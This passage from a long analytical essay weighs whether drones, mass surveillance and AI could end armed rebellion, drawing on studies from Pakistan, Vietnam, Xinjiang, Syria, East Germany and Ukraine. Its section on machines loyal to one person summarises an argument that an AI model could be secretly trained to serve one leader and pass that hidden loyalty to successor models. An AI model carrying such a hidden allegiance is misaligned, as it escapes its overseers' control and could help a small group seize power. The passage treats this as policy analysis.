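| Lyall, Afghanistan | Air strikes | Attacks on troops for 90 days | Rose |
| Dell and Querubin, Vietnam | Bombing | Insurgent activity, local government | Insurgents gained |
| Kocher and colleagues, Vietnam | Bombing | Control of hamlets | Insurgents gained |

The precision of the strikes probably explains much of the difference between Pakistan and Vietnam. When a missile targets one man, his neighbours have a reason to avoid him, but they have no way to stay safe when bombs fall on the whole hamlet. Research in Iraq cited by Shaver and Shapiro (2017) supports this, finding that insurgent violence rose after Coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed them. The likely reason is that civilians withhold information from whichever side has just hurt them.

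But precision does not explain every result. Lyall found that civilian deaths made little difference in Afghanistan, and he had earlier studied Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled more or less at random between 2000 and 2005. Insurgent attacks from those villages fell by 24 per cent compared with similar villages that were not shelled. The recruitment curve in Kress and Szechtman's model therefore seems to have sloped upwards in Iraq and possibly downwards in Chechnya. Chechen villagers may have feared the Russians enough to push the rebels out, or the shelling may have killed or scattered the rebels' supporters.

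Soldiers on the ground can act on information, as in Iraq, but they are also targets, as in Afghanistan. Replacing them with armed drones would remove those targets, but it would also leave nobody to protect villagers who had informed, unless the drones could do that too.

The choice of outcome may matter most. Five of the seven studies in the table count attacks or other violence, which is a poor measure of who is winning. Kalyvas expects little violence in zone 5, because rebels who fully control a place have no need for it. A quiet district could therefore be one that drones have pacified or one that the rebels govern without opposition. The two Vietnam studies measured control and local government directly, and both found that the state had lost ground. No study of drones in Pakistan has measured these outcomes with comparable data, so the best evidence that drones work there concerns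 how often militants attacked, not who ran the villages.

### How insurgencies end

To study victory, researchers have to compare whole wars. *How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010), a RAND Corporation study, examined 89 insurgencies. Governments won 28, insurgents won 26, 19 had mixed outcomes, and 16 were still going on. The median war lasted about ten years.

Sanctuary and foreign help made a large difference to insurgents. In wars with a clear winner, insurgents with a state sponsor won about twice as often as they lost. If the sponsor withdrew its help, they lost about four times as often as they won. Foreign powers intervened directly with troops or bombing in 21 of the wars, but the governments they helped had no better record than governments without significant help, according to the figures in Fabius Maximus' *A look at the history of victories over insurgents* (2010).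 This may be partly because foreigners step in when a government is already losing. RAND also found that governments tend to lose when their foreign backers leave mid-campaign.

These findings are correlations, and RAND warns against using them to predict a particular war, but two are relevant to the claim about drones. Insurgencies rarely succeeded in middle-income, urbanised countries even before drones existed. Most states that can afford a large surveillance fleet are such countries, so a lack of successful rebellions there would not prove that drones prevented them. Centralised, hierarchical groups also won more often than loose networks. Surveillance pushes groups to split into small cells, as Hezbollah has done, which may help them survive but make them less likely to win.

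*Paths to Victory* (2013), a later RAND study by Paul, Clarke and colleagues, covered 71 insurgencies between 1944 and 2010. It tested 24 ideas about how to defeat insurgents against the outcomes and found strong support for 17. In its main set of cases, every winning government showed real commitment, adapted, and reduced the insurgents' tangible support, meaning recruits, weapons, money and shelter. No losing government did all three. The result is impressive but partly circular, since it is easy to call a government committed and adaptable once it has won.

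Tangible support is easier to judge independently. In RAND's earlier study of 30 insurgencies, *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* (2010), the ability to cut off this support was the best single predictor of government success. Popular support mattered too, mainly because supplies and recruits often come from the population, but a popular group can still run out of ammunition. A group with a generous foreign sponsor can keep fighting without being popular.

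Surveillance could most plausibly affect the outcome of a war by stopping weapons and recruits from reaching the insurgents. Drones can do this by watching a border or a mountain track, even if they never identify a fighter in a village. Pressure on suppliers can also cut off weapons, as China showed with the Myanmar rebels' ammunition supplier.

Governments that rely on force alone have a worse record. Paul, Clarke and Grill (2012), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008*, concluded that repression "wins phases, but usually not cases". A government that crushes an insurgency without addressing its causes often gets a few quiet years before the war resumes. A drone campaign that halves the number of attacks could be a similarly temporary success.

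### The Taliban's victory in 2021

In Afghanistan, American drones succeeded tactically but did not bring victory. They flew over the country from 2001, and by the 2010s they were striking there far more often than in Pakistan. In May 2016, a drone killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, as he drove through Pakistan. The Taliban named a successor within days, and five years later they ruled Afghanistan.

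A 2010 news report on RAND's *How Insurgencies End*, reproduced by the blog Feral Jundi, listed the Taliban's main advantages as sanctuary in another country and an opponent that was weak and dependent on direct foreign support. The Taliban would have been most vulnerable without their sanctuary in Pakistan, but they never lost it. In February 2020 the United States agreed to withdraw. It left while the war was still going on and took with it many of the contractors who kept the Afghan air force flying. The Afghan government collapsed in August 2021.

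The Taliban did not beat American surveillance while it was at full strength. They seized the city of Kunduz in 2015 and much of Ghazni in 2018, and both times American air power helped Afghan troops drive them out within about two weeks. They could hold large parts of the countryside, but they took and kept the cities only after the United States stopped most of its strikes against them. Air power and surveillance probably kept the cities out of Taliban control for years, but the Taliban survived and won by waiting until the United States decided to leave.

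A state fighting on its own territory cannot withdraw as a foreign army can. The Taliban's victory is therefore stronger evidence about foreign interventions than about a government that uses drones against its own rebels.

American surveillance was also very incomplete. At the peak in the mid-2010s, the US Air Force kept about 65 Predator and Reaper patrols in the air worldwide. Pakistan's tribal areas alone cover 27,220 km², so watching all of them continuously would have taken about 272 Reapers with Gorgon Stare. Most drones had only an ordinary narrow camera, and people watched the video. The drone studies described here all measure this partial, labour-intensive surveillance, and the studies of Vietnam and older insurgencies concern wars with even less surveillance.

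These studies are hard to extrapolate to a drone fleet that watches continuously. If Mir and Moore are right, a few drones had a large effect because militants could not tell when they were being watched, so much of the benefit may come before coverage is complete. Complete coverage could also catch the people who still took the risk of moving. But even with a low error rate, it could lead to many wrongful strikes and produce results closer to those in Vietnam.

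Two American drone strikes in Kabul illustrate the difference between following someone and knowing who he is. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation, drones tracked a white Toyota across the city for about eight hours. Analysts thought the driver was preparing a bombing for Islamic State. He was an aid worker, and the missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. In July 2022, when the United States no longer had troops in the country, it killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, on the balcony of a house in Kabul. Intelligence officers had spent months tracing his family and confirming that he lived there. The Taliban, who had let him stay in their capital, remained in power.

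## Surveillance of whole populations by the state

The analysts in Kabul could follow a car for eight hours, but they did not know who was driving it. A state that has governed a population for years has much better records. It issued people's identity cards, it can make phone companies register their customers, and its police can question people at home. Such a state might find the organisers of a rebellion before they have any weapons and so prevent an armed group from forming. This is the strongest case for the claim, although drones play little part in it.

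### From a population to a list

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) describes China's surveillance system, the Golden Shield Project, which the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. A local police database holds each resident's photograph, identity number, address and household. A second lists people the police consider a threat. Hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports have terminals that scan identity cards. If a blacklisted person with a complaint against local officials books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. Street cameras were added in a second phase, and face recognition later.

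Reading a card number is far easier than recognising a fighter from the air, and the number lets police combine records from different places. Suppose a city has a million people, and phone records place 2,000 of them near each of three arson attacks. If people's movements were unrelated to the attacks and to each other, the expected number near all three would be 1,000,000 × 0.002³, or 0.008. Anyone on all three lists therefore almost certainly took part or had an ordinary reason to be there, such as fighting the fires. Police can also start from one known organiser before any attack. If he regularly calls 20 people and each of them calls 20 others, police get at most 420 names, few enough for detectives to investigate individually.

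Looking at every point in Xinjiang, China's largest region, once every ten minutes would take about 285,000 of the small drones imagined for Myanmar, all in the air at once. By contrast, a card reader at a railway station checks everyone who takes a train there. Drones could still help police follow or catch people already on the list.

### The platform in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in the far west of China, has about 25 million people, some 13 million of them Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Its police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a Berlin security company reverse-engineered the phone app officials use to communicate with the platform.

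The platform tracks people's phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitors their use of electricity and petrol stations. Officials add details from home visits, down to a person's height in centimetres. The platform flags people who use a phone registered to someone else, use more electricity than normal or leave their home area without permission. It then sends an official to investigate. The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and includes a question about residents who rarely use their front door. Checkpoints are linked to the platform, so police can bar one person from leaving the country and another from leaving town, while most workers travel freely.

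Human Rights Watch could examine the app but not the central system behind it. The decision rules seem crude. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies*, advanced computer vision collects the data, but simple rules rather than machine learning determine detentions. People also make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, whom the platform had apparently flagged and officials had then evaluated.

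In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, according to a police bulletin leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64 per cent) to "education and training" and placed 706 (3 per cent) in criminal detention.

The "education" took place in camps that, by credible estimates, held up to one million people, or one in 13 of Xinjiang's Turkic Muslims. Detainees had no right to a lawyer, and guards tortured some of them. Radio Free Asia's *UN human rights chief issues damning report on Chinese abuses in Xinjiang* reported that a UN assessment found "serious human rights violations". The Chinese government calls the camps vocational training centres and says it has closed them.

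These numbers suggest that the platform did not need to recognise organisers accurately. False positives matter much less to a government that is willing to lock up the people it wrongly flags. The Chinese government says it arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang between 2014 and early 2019. Even if all of them were terrorists, a million detainees would be 77 times as many.

The system also needed many people. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 advertisements for police and other security jobs in the year from August 2016, or one for every 250 residents. The US State Department's *2022 Report on International Religious Freedom* describes a programme that made Uyghurs accept officials as "relatives" living in their homes, and reports that the authorities encouraged or required neighbours to spy on each other. It also cites a research group's finding that police had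 used face recognition and number-plate cameras to screen 23 million residents, nearly everyone in the region.

### Attacks before and after 2017

Xinjiang had serious political violence before the platform existed. Riots in Urumqi, the regional capital, killed nearly 200 people in July 2009. In March 2014 attackers with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming, in south-western China, and in May bombers killed 39 at a market in Urumqi. The last publicly known attack to kill several people in Xinjiang was in February 2017, when three men with knives killed five people in Pishan county.

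Official figures on what happened next are unreliable. In August 2019 the Chinese government said that Xinjiang had gone nearly three years without a terrorist incident, although the regional authorities had announced the Pishan attack two and a half years earlier. The government has also hidden attacks. It took two months to confirm one at a coal mine in Aksu in September 2015, and then reported 16 deaths, while Radio Free Asia had reported at least 50. OHCHR (2022), the UN human rights office's assessment, records that the office had been seeking access to the region since 2018 to check what was happening there.

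Smaller attacks may therefore have gone unreported, but the fall in violence is probably real, because a sustained armed campaign would be hard to conceal for nine years, even in Xinjiang. Its cause is harder to establish. The number of known attacks had already dropped by 2016, before the platform was in wide use. The police build-up, mass detentions and confiscation of passports then came at about the same time as the new technology, and no comparable region had the detentions without the platform.

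Mass detention can defeat a rebellion without computers. In Kenya in the 1950s, the British colonial government put at least 80,000 people in camps and forced about a million Kikuyu into guarded villages. It crushed the Mau Mau uprising using paper records, though Kenya still became independent in 1963. In Xinjiang, the technology probably made it possible to control a whole population while most people kept working, which would be difficult with camps and guarded villages alone.

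Xinjiang is also evidence only about preventing armed resistance. The government already controlled all the region's towns and roads, and no insurgency there held territory.

### Facial recognition and protests in China

The rest of China offers better statistics because cities bought surveillance technology at different times. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied how face recognition affected unrest in China's prefectures, the level of government below the province. They had records of 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

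Police buy more of this software after unrest, so a simple comparison would make the software look like a cause of protests. The study used the weather to get around this. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can make the difference between a protest and a quiet day. If face recognition works, good protest weather should lead to fewer extra protests in places that already have a lot of it. In simplified form, the model is

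unrest = prefecture's usual level + quarter's usual level + a × weather + b × AI + c × (weather × AI) + chance

In the basic version, a is 0.92 and c is −0.23, with everything measured in standard deviations, which reflect how much each quantity typically varies. When weather becomes one standard deviation more favourable to protest, unrest therefore rises by 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, but by 0.69, a quarter less, in one with police AI a standard deviation above average. This reduction is only borderline statistically significant in the basic version, but it is clearer in the versions that control for population.

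Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, but a large stock of cameras combined with police AI cut the effect of weather on unrest by more than half. AI bought by other government departments made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run cities. Police forces that bought the software also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is some of the best evidence for the Loyalty premise, since it suggests software can replace some of the people who might refuse orders.

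Most of these incidents were protests and public demands rather than armed attacks. People who stay home because of a thunderstorm are also not very determined opponents, so the study is better evidence about casual protesters than about people prepared to fight. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

### Surveillance and political prisoners

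Xu assumes that a protest needs a few committed opponents to organise it and many moderates to join. A ruler who cannot tell the two groups apart has to spend on schools, clinics and welfare to keep the moderates content. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper.

To test this, he compared Chinese counties before and after they received new systems. Spending on public security rose 4 to 12 per cent more in counties that had completed the first phase of Golden Shield than in others, depending on the statistical method. The 660 counties and city districts that piloted street cameras between 2008 and 2012 had, on average, about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than the others. The average was only 0.13, so the number almost doubled. Welfare and farm spending also grew more slowly in counties with better surveillance, as the theory predicts.

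An average of 0.13 is just one known political prisoner per county about every eight years, and many of those people had only written something online. The study therefore supports the idea that surveillance helps police arrest activists, but it cannot show how many of them would have taken up arms.

By 2017 the pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but his data cannot show which explanation is right. The first would support the claim that surveillance could end armed resistance, while the second would weaken it. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that surveillance makes people in China follow everyday rules, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying. A government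 might then have to keep making visible arrests to keep people as afraid as before.

Russia has used face recognition to stop protests before they start. *From Democracies to Autocracies* reports that by 2022 the Moscow metro's system, introduced as a convenient way to pay fares, had led to the detention of 141 residents over protests. Police also arrested known protesters ahead of public holidays, before anyone had planned a demonstration.

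Mass surveillance works best against people the police already know. In March 2024, four gunmen linked to Islamic State killed more than 140 people at a concert hall on the edge of Moscow, which has one of the densest camera networks in the world. The cameras did not prevent the attack, but police caught the suspects within a day. A group that lost all its members after each attack could not sustain an insurgency.

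### Internet access and killings in Syria

Syria is a test of digital surveillance after a rebellion has begun. The political scientist Anita Gohdes compared the government's killings in places with and without internet access. In early figures she presented at a hackers' conference (Gohdes 2014), about one in four killings targeted a particular person where the internet was fully accessible, compared with less than one in ten where there was no access. Her later book covers 2011 to 2015 and finds the same pattern, according to her summary in a 2024 CPH Tech Policy Brief.

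The likely reason is that people who were online left information the government could use. But the government also controlled the network and cut it off during some offensives, so part of the difference may reflect where it chose to bombard whole districts. Digital surveillance mattered less where the government had people on the ground to gather intelligence, which suggests that in Syria it partly replaced informers. In Xinjiang, the police use both.

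More selective killing did not end the rebellion. By mid-2015 the government had lost most of Syria's territory, and it recovered only with Russian and Iranian help. In December 2024 it fell to a rebel offensive that lasted less than two weeks, after much of its army had stopped fighting. The government had spied on its people for half a century and still had files on many of them.

### What a contested region lacks

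A population database works only if the state can keep it up to date. Officials have to register births, deaths and changes of address, and shops have to ask for identification before they sell a phone. Someone also has to visit the people the software flags. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* (Deng, Demes and Chen) describes how China has merged its digital surveillance with grassroots organisations, which give the Party a presence in every neighbourhood.

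Myanmar's government has nothing comparable in much of the country. In its October 2024 census, it could complete the count in only 145 of 330 townships. Many people in rebel areas use Thai phone cards or Starlink, so the state's phone companies have no record of their calls. In the towns it holds, however, the army has begun to check travellers electronically against lists of wanted people. These checks make it harder for rebels to move through government territory but do little against those who stay outside it.

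As in Kalyvas's theory, the state learns most where it is already in control. Rebels can keep officials out of villages they control and punish residents who register. A state might extend its records to these villages, but only after retaking them.

A rich, well-organised state can therefore prevent a rebellion much more easily than a poor state can end one. As with drones, it is hard to tell how much the databases add, because successful rebellions are rare in rich, well-organised states.

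### What the records miss

People who expect punishment hide their opinions, so a ruler may not know how unpopular he is. Surveys have the same problem. For *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025), Chen and Zhan asked more than 2,000 people how acceptable they found four forms of digital control, including cameras in public places. Respondents who feared surveillance had a reason to call it acceptable even if they objected to it.

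AI could reduce this problem, because software that reads private messages can pick up complaints that people wouldn't make to a pollster. But people who know about the software may stop putting complaints in their messages. The software would then have to rely on indirect signs and would make more mistakes.

Even a state that knew everyone's opinions accurately might not be able to predict an uprising. In an example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, 100 people stand in a square. The first will riot alone, the second will join if one person is rioting, the third if two are, and so on, so all 100 end up rioting. Now suppose the second person waits for two others instead of one. The crowd is almost as angry as before, but nobody joins the first person.

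A government can exploit this by arresting the first person, roughly as the Moscow police do before holidays. But that person has to be on the list, and a new event can change many people's thresholds overnight. Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2025) show in a model that preventive repression makes protest less predictable, so as a state gets better at stopping the protests it expects, most of those it still faces may be unexpected. Nandong finds in *State surveillance and collective dissent* that surveillance can create a climate of fear but can also help citizens coordinate when they have access to public information.

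China had a surprise of this kind in November 2022. A fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese people blamed the city's Covid restrictions for trapping the victims. Protests began in Urumqi, one of the most heavily watched cities in the world, and spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities within days. Police used phone data to trace some of the participants, and the protests soon stopped. The government also dropped most of its Covid restrictions within weeks. The protesters were unarmed and got much of what they wanted, though the government would surely have responded differently to a demand for the Party to give up power. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that rulers who rely on AI to predict dissent tend to swing between tightening control and abruptly loosening it, and gives China as the example.

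The records may also be false. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) points out that a government that censors independent sources comes to depend on regional officials and security services, who can exploit that dependence for their own ends. The app in Xinjiang scores officials on the tasks they complete, so an official who needs a better score can invent a home visit or report a harmless neighbour. AI could plausibly reduce this fraud by checking reported visits against the location of the official's phone. It would help less if senior officials did not want the truth, since they decide what the software looks for.

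Corruption can let a state's opponents use its records against it. Russian officials sell phone and travel data so routinely that in 2020 the investigative group Bellingcat bought enough to identify the security agents who had followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. An armed group could use the same market to find police officers' homes. Automated systems need fewer clerks, so there are fewer people to bribe, but a single leak from a central database can expose everyone in it. In 2022 a hacker offered for sale what appeared to be Shanghai police records on a billion people.

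East Germany is the classic case of a well-informed police state that fell. By 1989 its security service, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and at least 170,000 informers, or one for roughly every 60 of the country's 16 million people. Software could now do much of their work. *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* describes how the Stasi stationed officers in post offices to open letters, and argues that modern surveillance can match or improve on such methods.

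The Stasi failed despite being well informed. It had infiltrated the opposition groups and was reporting widespread discontent to the Party leadership months before the regime fell. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Thousands of armed police and soldiers were waiting, but nobody ordered them to shoot.

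## Arguments about force that needs no soldiers

Nobody ordered the troops in Leipzig to shoot, but other rulers have given that order and been ignored. In October 2000, huge crowds in Belgrade, Serbia, demanded that Slobodan Milošević give up power. Police ignored an order to fire on them, and some later said it was because they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). Milošević conceded defeat within days. A machine would not hesitate for that reason, so the Loyalty premise depends partly on how often such refusals have decided the outcome.

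### When soldiers refuse orders

Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to topple a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Unarmed campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and armed ones 26 per cent. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, large-scale defection by the security forces more than quadrupled the chances of success. If that figure refers to odds, defection would raise a 25 per cent chance of success to about 60 per cent.

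Many campaigns won without such a defection, however. The security forces defected in about 52 per cent of the successful unarmed campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful armed ones. Roughly two-thirds of the armed groups that won thus defeated forces that largely kept obeying orders, so a government whose machines cannot refuse an order could still lose.

The measure counts only a systematic breakdown in obedience, so it leaves out soldiers who fight half-heartedly. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2026) separates several kinds of disloyalty. Unarmed campaigns made soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and switching sides were more likely in armed campaigns. The Afghan army in 2021 and the Syrian army in 2024 collapsed when many soldiers stopped fighting for a government they expected to lose. Machines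 would not desert to save their lives, so automation might matter most in the last weeks of a war.

This also makes cause and effect hard to separate. Defection helps to bring a ruler down, but soldiers also abandon rulers who are already falling. The data are also disputed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) re-examined Chenoweth and Stephan's book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) and found misreported results and no clear basis for the claim that unarmed campaigns do substantially better. Chenoweth and Stephan published corrected tables in April 2026. The criticism is mainly about the advantage of nonviolence, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on any single number from this research.

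Recent cases show more directly what a military's refusal to fire on civilians can do. Chenoweth and Cebul (2026) recount in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* that Bangladesh's government killed hundreds of protesters in July 2024 and that the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled in August. The night before she left, her generals decided not to fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. In Tanzania, a crackdown in late 2025 killed more than a thousand people, and the government stayed in power.

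Rulers have become better at keeping soldiers from refusing orders, even without robots. Harvard Magazine reports that 65 per cent of unarmed campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but less than 34 per cent have since 2010. Armed campaigns have also become less effective. Chenoweth attributes much of the decline to fewer defections. Governments train their forces to resist sympathy for protesters, purge officers whose loyalty they doubt, and bring in foreign troops, as Bahrain did from Saudi Arabia.

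These methods can backfire. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found that mass defection was more likely where rulers had used many different measures to protect themselves from their own forces. But *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* links security forces that are personally loyal to a dictator with fewer major uprisings and harsher repression. Perhaps favoured units stay loyal while neglected ones leave. Machines could give a ruler loyal forces without creating resentful ones, but only if he really controlled the machines.

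### Machines loyal to one person

Forethought, a research organisation, argues that AI could let a very small group seize a state. The argument has five steps.

1. Even dictators need the help of many people, who can refuse.
2. AI will be able to replace soldiers and officials.
3. Military competition will push governments to deploy it.
4. The machines may obey one person, openly or secretly.
5. Control of part of the armed forces may be enough, since a few battalions have carried out successful coups when other units did not intervene.

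The second step depends on AI that surpasses top human experts in strategy, weapons development and hacking, and on robots that can fully replace soldiers. In its April 2025 report, Forethought described these abilities as far beyond the systems of the time. The third step is better supported, because both armies in Ukraine have adopted new weapons within weeks of seeing the enemy use them.

The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Forethought does not expect machines to serve one leader by default, because lawmakers and officers would object. But a head of state who already commands the army could insist on it, especially in a war. Programmers would also have to decide what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about whether an order is legal. Or the head of an AI company could have a model trained to serve him secretly, and that model could pass the hidden loyalty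 to its successors.

Forethought proposes that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers and let no single person direct enough machines to stage a coup. These safeguards seem useful in a democracy that adopts them early, but a dictator who buys drones to protect himself from his own officers has strong reason to reject them.

The last step is plausible for a coup but does not carry over to a rebellion. A few battalions can take a capital if everyone else waits to see who wins. Myanmar's army, with about 350,000 personnel, took power in one morning in 2021 and then lost much of the country. A small automated force could likewise seize a government and still be unable to find guerrillas in the countryside.

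### A state that needs its people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments have had a reason to educate their citizens and grant them rights because states have depended on them for taxes, labour and military service. If AI produces most of the wealth and does the work of police and soldiers, the state loses that reason even if every official means well.

Soldiers can refuse particular orders, and they may revolt if the government badly mistreats the communities they come from. Automation would weaken both restraints on the government. It could also give the government less reason to offer concessions, which have often helped to end insurgencies.

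*Gradual Disempowerment* compares this future with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and so need less from taxpayers. The comparison supports the idea that such governments listen less to their citizens, but not that they are safe from revolt. Libya had oil money in 2011, but Muammar Gaddafi still needed soldiers, and parts of his army joined the uprising that overthrew him with NATO's help. A state with both AI income and automated forces would be in a stronger position than any rentier state has been, so there is no close historical precedent.

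### Whether ruling still requires legitimacy

The main reply to these arguments is that beating an army is easier than ruling a population. A ruler wants something from a territory, such as taxes, food or metal, and people who reject his right to rule can keep it from him by striking, hiding goods, sabotaging railways or sheltering saboteurs. American-led forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003 and then fought insurgents for years. Robots might win battles faster, but they would not persuade anyone to accept the government.

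The counter-reply is that this veto weakens as production becomes automated. Let a be the share of a region's output that depends on local workers, and c the share of that work that continues when people resist. The ruler then receives this fraction of normal output:

(1 − a) + a × c

If 80 per cent of output depends on local workers and half of them stop work, output falls to 60 per cent of normal. If only 10 per cent depends on them, the same strike leaves output at 95 per cent. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. At that price, a government could replace strikers in many jobs if the robots could do the work.

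Sabotage is harder to defeat through automation, since an explosion stops an automated mine as well as a staffed one. But a ruler who wants only a mine and a pipeline has much less ground to watch. The table applies the earlier Myanmar estimate, with one look every ten minutes, to a 1,000 km pipeline.

| Area watched | Size | Drones in the air | Fleet if a third fly at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km on each side of the pipeline | 2,000 km² | 340 | 1,000 |
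| 20 km on each side | 40,000 km² | 6,900 | 21,000 |
| Whole country | 676,000 km² | 116,000 | 350,000 |

The narrow strip might be enough against people who have to walk up to the pipe. Against cheap attack drones with a range of 20 km, the state would need the wide strip and a guard fleet twenty times larger. The wide strip would still cover only 6 per cent of Myanmar. If the state needed nothing from the rest of the country, it could leave much of that area to the rebels. They would survive and hold territory, but they would have little leverage to force the government to negotiate.

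Legitimacy also matters less to a government that is willing to kill or expel everyone near the mine. Human soldiers have carried out many massacres, but their conscience has sometimes protected people, and an automated force would remove that protection. The main remaining restraints would then be foreign pressure and the reluctance of the people who control the machines.

### What AI was doing in Ukraine by late 2026

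The best public evidence of how much military work AI has taken over comes from the war in Ukraine, although the United States and China may have more advanced systems they have not used openly.

AI already helps run battle networks. Ukraine's Delta system combines drone video, satellite images and other reports, and software searches them for vehicles and troop movements. Kostiuk and colleagues write that such tools have cut the time needed to turn raw data into a decision from days to minutes. One Ukrainian drone, the Saker Scout, can identify up to 64 types of military target and transmit their coordinates. When their study appeared in February 2026, people still controlled the decision to kill.

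Armies have also deployed drones that finish an attack by themselves after a pilot has chosen the target, mainly to counter jamming. Letting the drone choose the target is a much larger step. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

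Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer, trained on data from more than 82,000 combat missions, turns a commander's objective into routes and tasks for several drones. Kostiuk and colleagues found that Ukrainian units typically fly only three to eight drones at once in combat. They describe this as limited teamwork that reduces the operator's workload rather than a fully autonomous swarm.

Cargo drones work in a similar way. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes an operator who marks an area on a map and software that plans the group's routes. The drones fly without GPS, and the operator takes manual control of each only in the final minutes. The technology helped one battalion double its deliveries within a month.

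If each operator flew three to eight drones, the 116,000 drones in the air over Myanmar would need between 14,500 and 39,000 operators on duty. Three shifts a day would require between 43,500 and 116,000 people. If only 100 operators were on duty, each would have to supervise 1,160 drones, at least 145 times as many as Swarmer's users typically fly.

Ground robots are further behind. One Ukrainian brigade has tested AI navigation for a ground robot during a combat mission, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026). The test was a demonstration of steering, not of deciding whom to shoot.

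*Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which Russian drones defeated 28 armed Ukrainian ground robots that attacked without any soldiers. Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* attributes the account to Russian sources, who had a reason to publicise a Ukrainian failure. Some of the robots carried grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons, and others were built to blow themselves up. Ukrainian ground robots usually have remote operators, so an assault without soldiers on the field still involves soldiers elsewhere.

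Axe thinks the next such assault might succeed because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots. When Kostiuk and colleagues did their research, units typically had only two or three robots for every 30 soldiers, so they could not risk one to rescue another. Multi-purpose armed models cost from $30,000 to more than $100,000, while the FPV drones used to attack them cost a few hundred dollars.

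### What an automated force still depends on

Replacing soldiers changes whom a ruler has to trust. The Myanmar fleet's operators and 17,500 technicians would total at least 61,000 people, about a sixth of the army's size at the time of the coup. A ruler could pay and watch that many people more easily than a whole army, but the operators and technicians could still go on strike.

If each drone used 200 watts in flight, 116,000 of them would use about 23 megawatts, roughly the output of a small power station. Delivering that power to thousands of charging sites would be harder than generating it, and some sites would be in areas where rebels could cut the lines.

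Manufacturing is a larger constraint for most governments. Kasapoğlu (2026), in *The Rise Of Machine-Speed Adaptive Hyperwar In Ukraine’s Drone Campaign*, finds that even Ukraine, which makes millions of drones, relies heavily on Chinese motors, sensors, battery cells and rare-earth elements. A ruler who replaces soldiers with imported machines no longer depends on troops who can refuse to fire, but he comes to depend on foreign suppliers who can withhold batteries or software updates. Only a few states, most clearly China, could come close to building such a force alone.

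Drone forces also depend on data links. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that Ukraine's reliance on a single commercial satellite provider leaves its army vulnerable, and Russia's troops suffered when they lost access to Starlink. More onboard autonomy would reduce the need for a constant connection, but a central commander would still need a way to change the machines' orders. Anyone who captured that channel might be able to command them too.

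Control of the software may be an automated state's greatest vulnerability. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* points out that most dictators fall to their close supporters. In an automated state, those supporters would include the engineers who update the machines. Human defections usually spread from unit to unit, which gives a ruler some time to react, but a hostile update could turn thousands of drones against him at once. The ruler's death could be just as dangerous to the regime if the machines obeyed only him, because his heirs would have to fight over the controls. Rebels have often gained ground when a regime split at the top, and automation does not remove that opportunity.

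### Whether rebels would gain as much

Rebels already fly cheap drones, and autonomy would make them easier to fly and harder to jam. Once someone has written the software, copying it costs almost nothing.

However, in both Lanchester's and Deitchman's equations, if autonomy doubles the effectiveness of each side's fighters, the war goes twice as fast but has the same winner. Rebels benefit only if autonomy improves their attacks more than it improves the state's ability to find and strike them.

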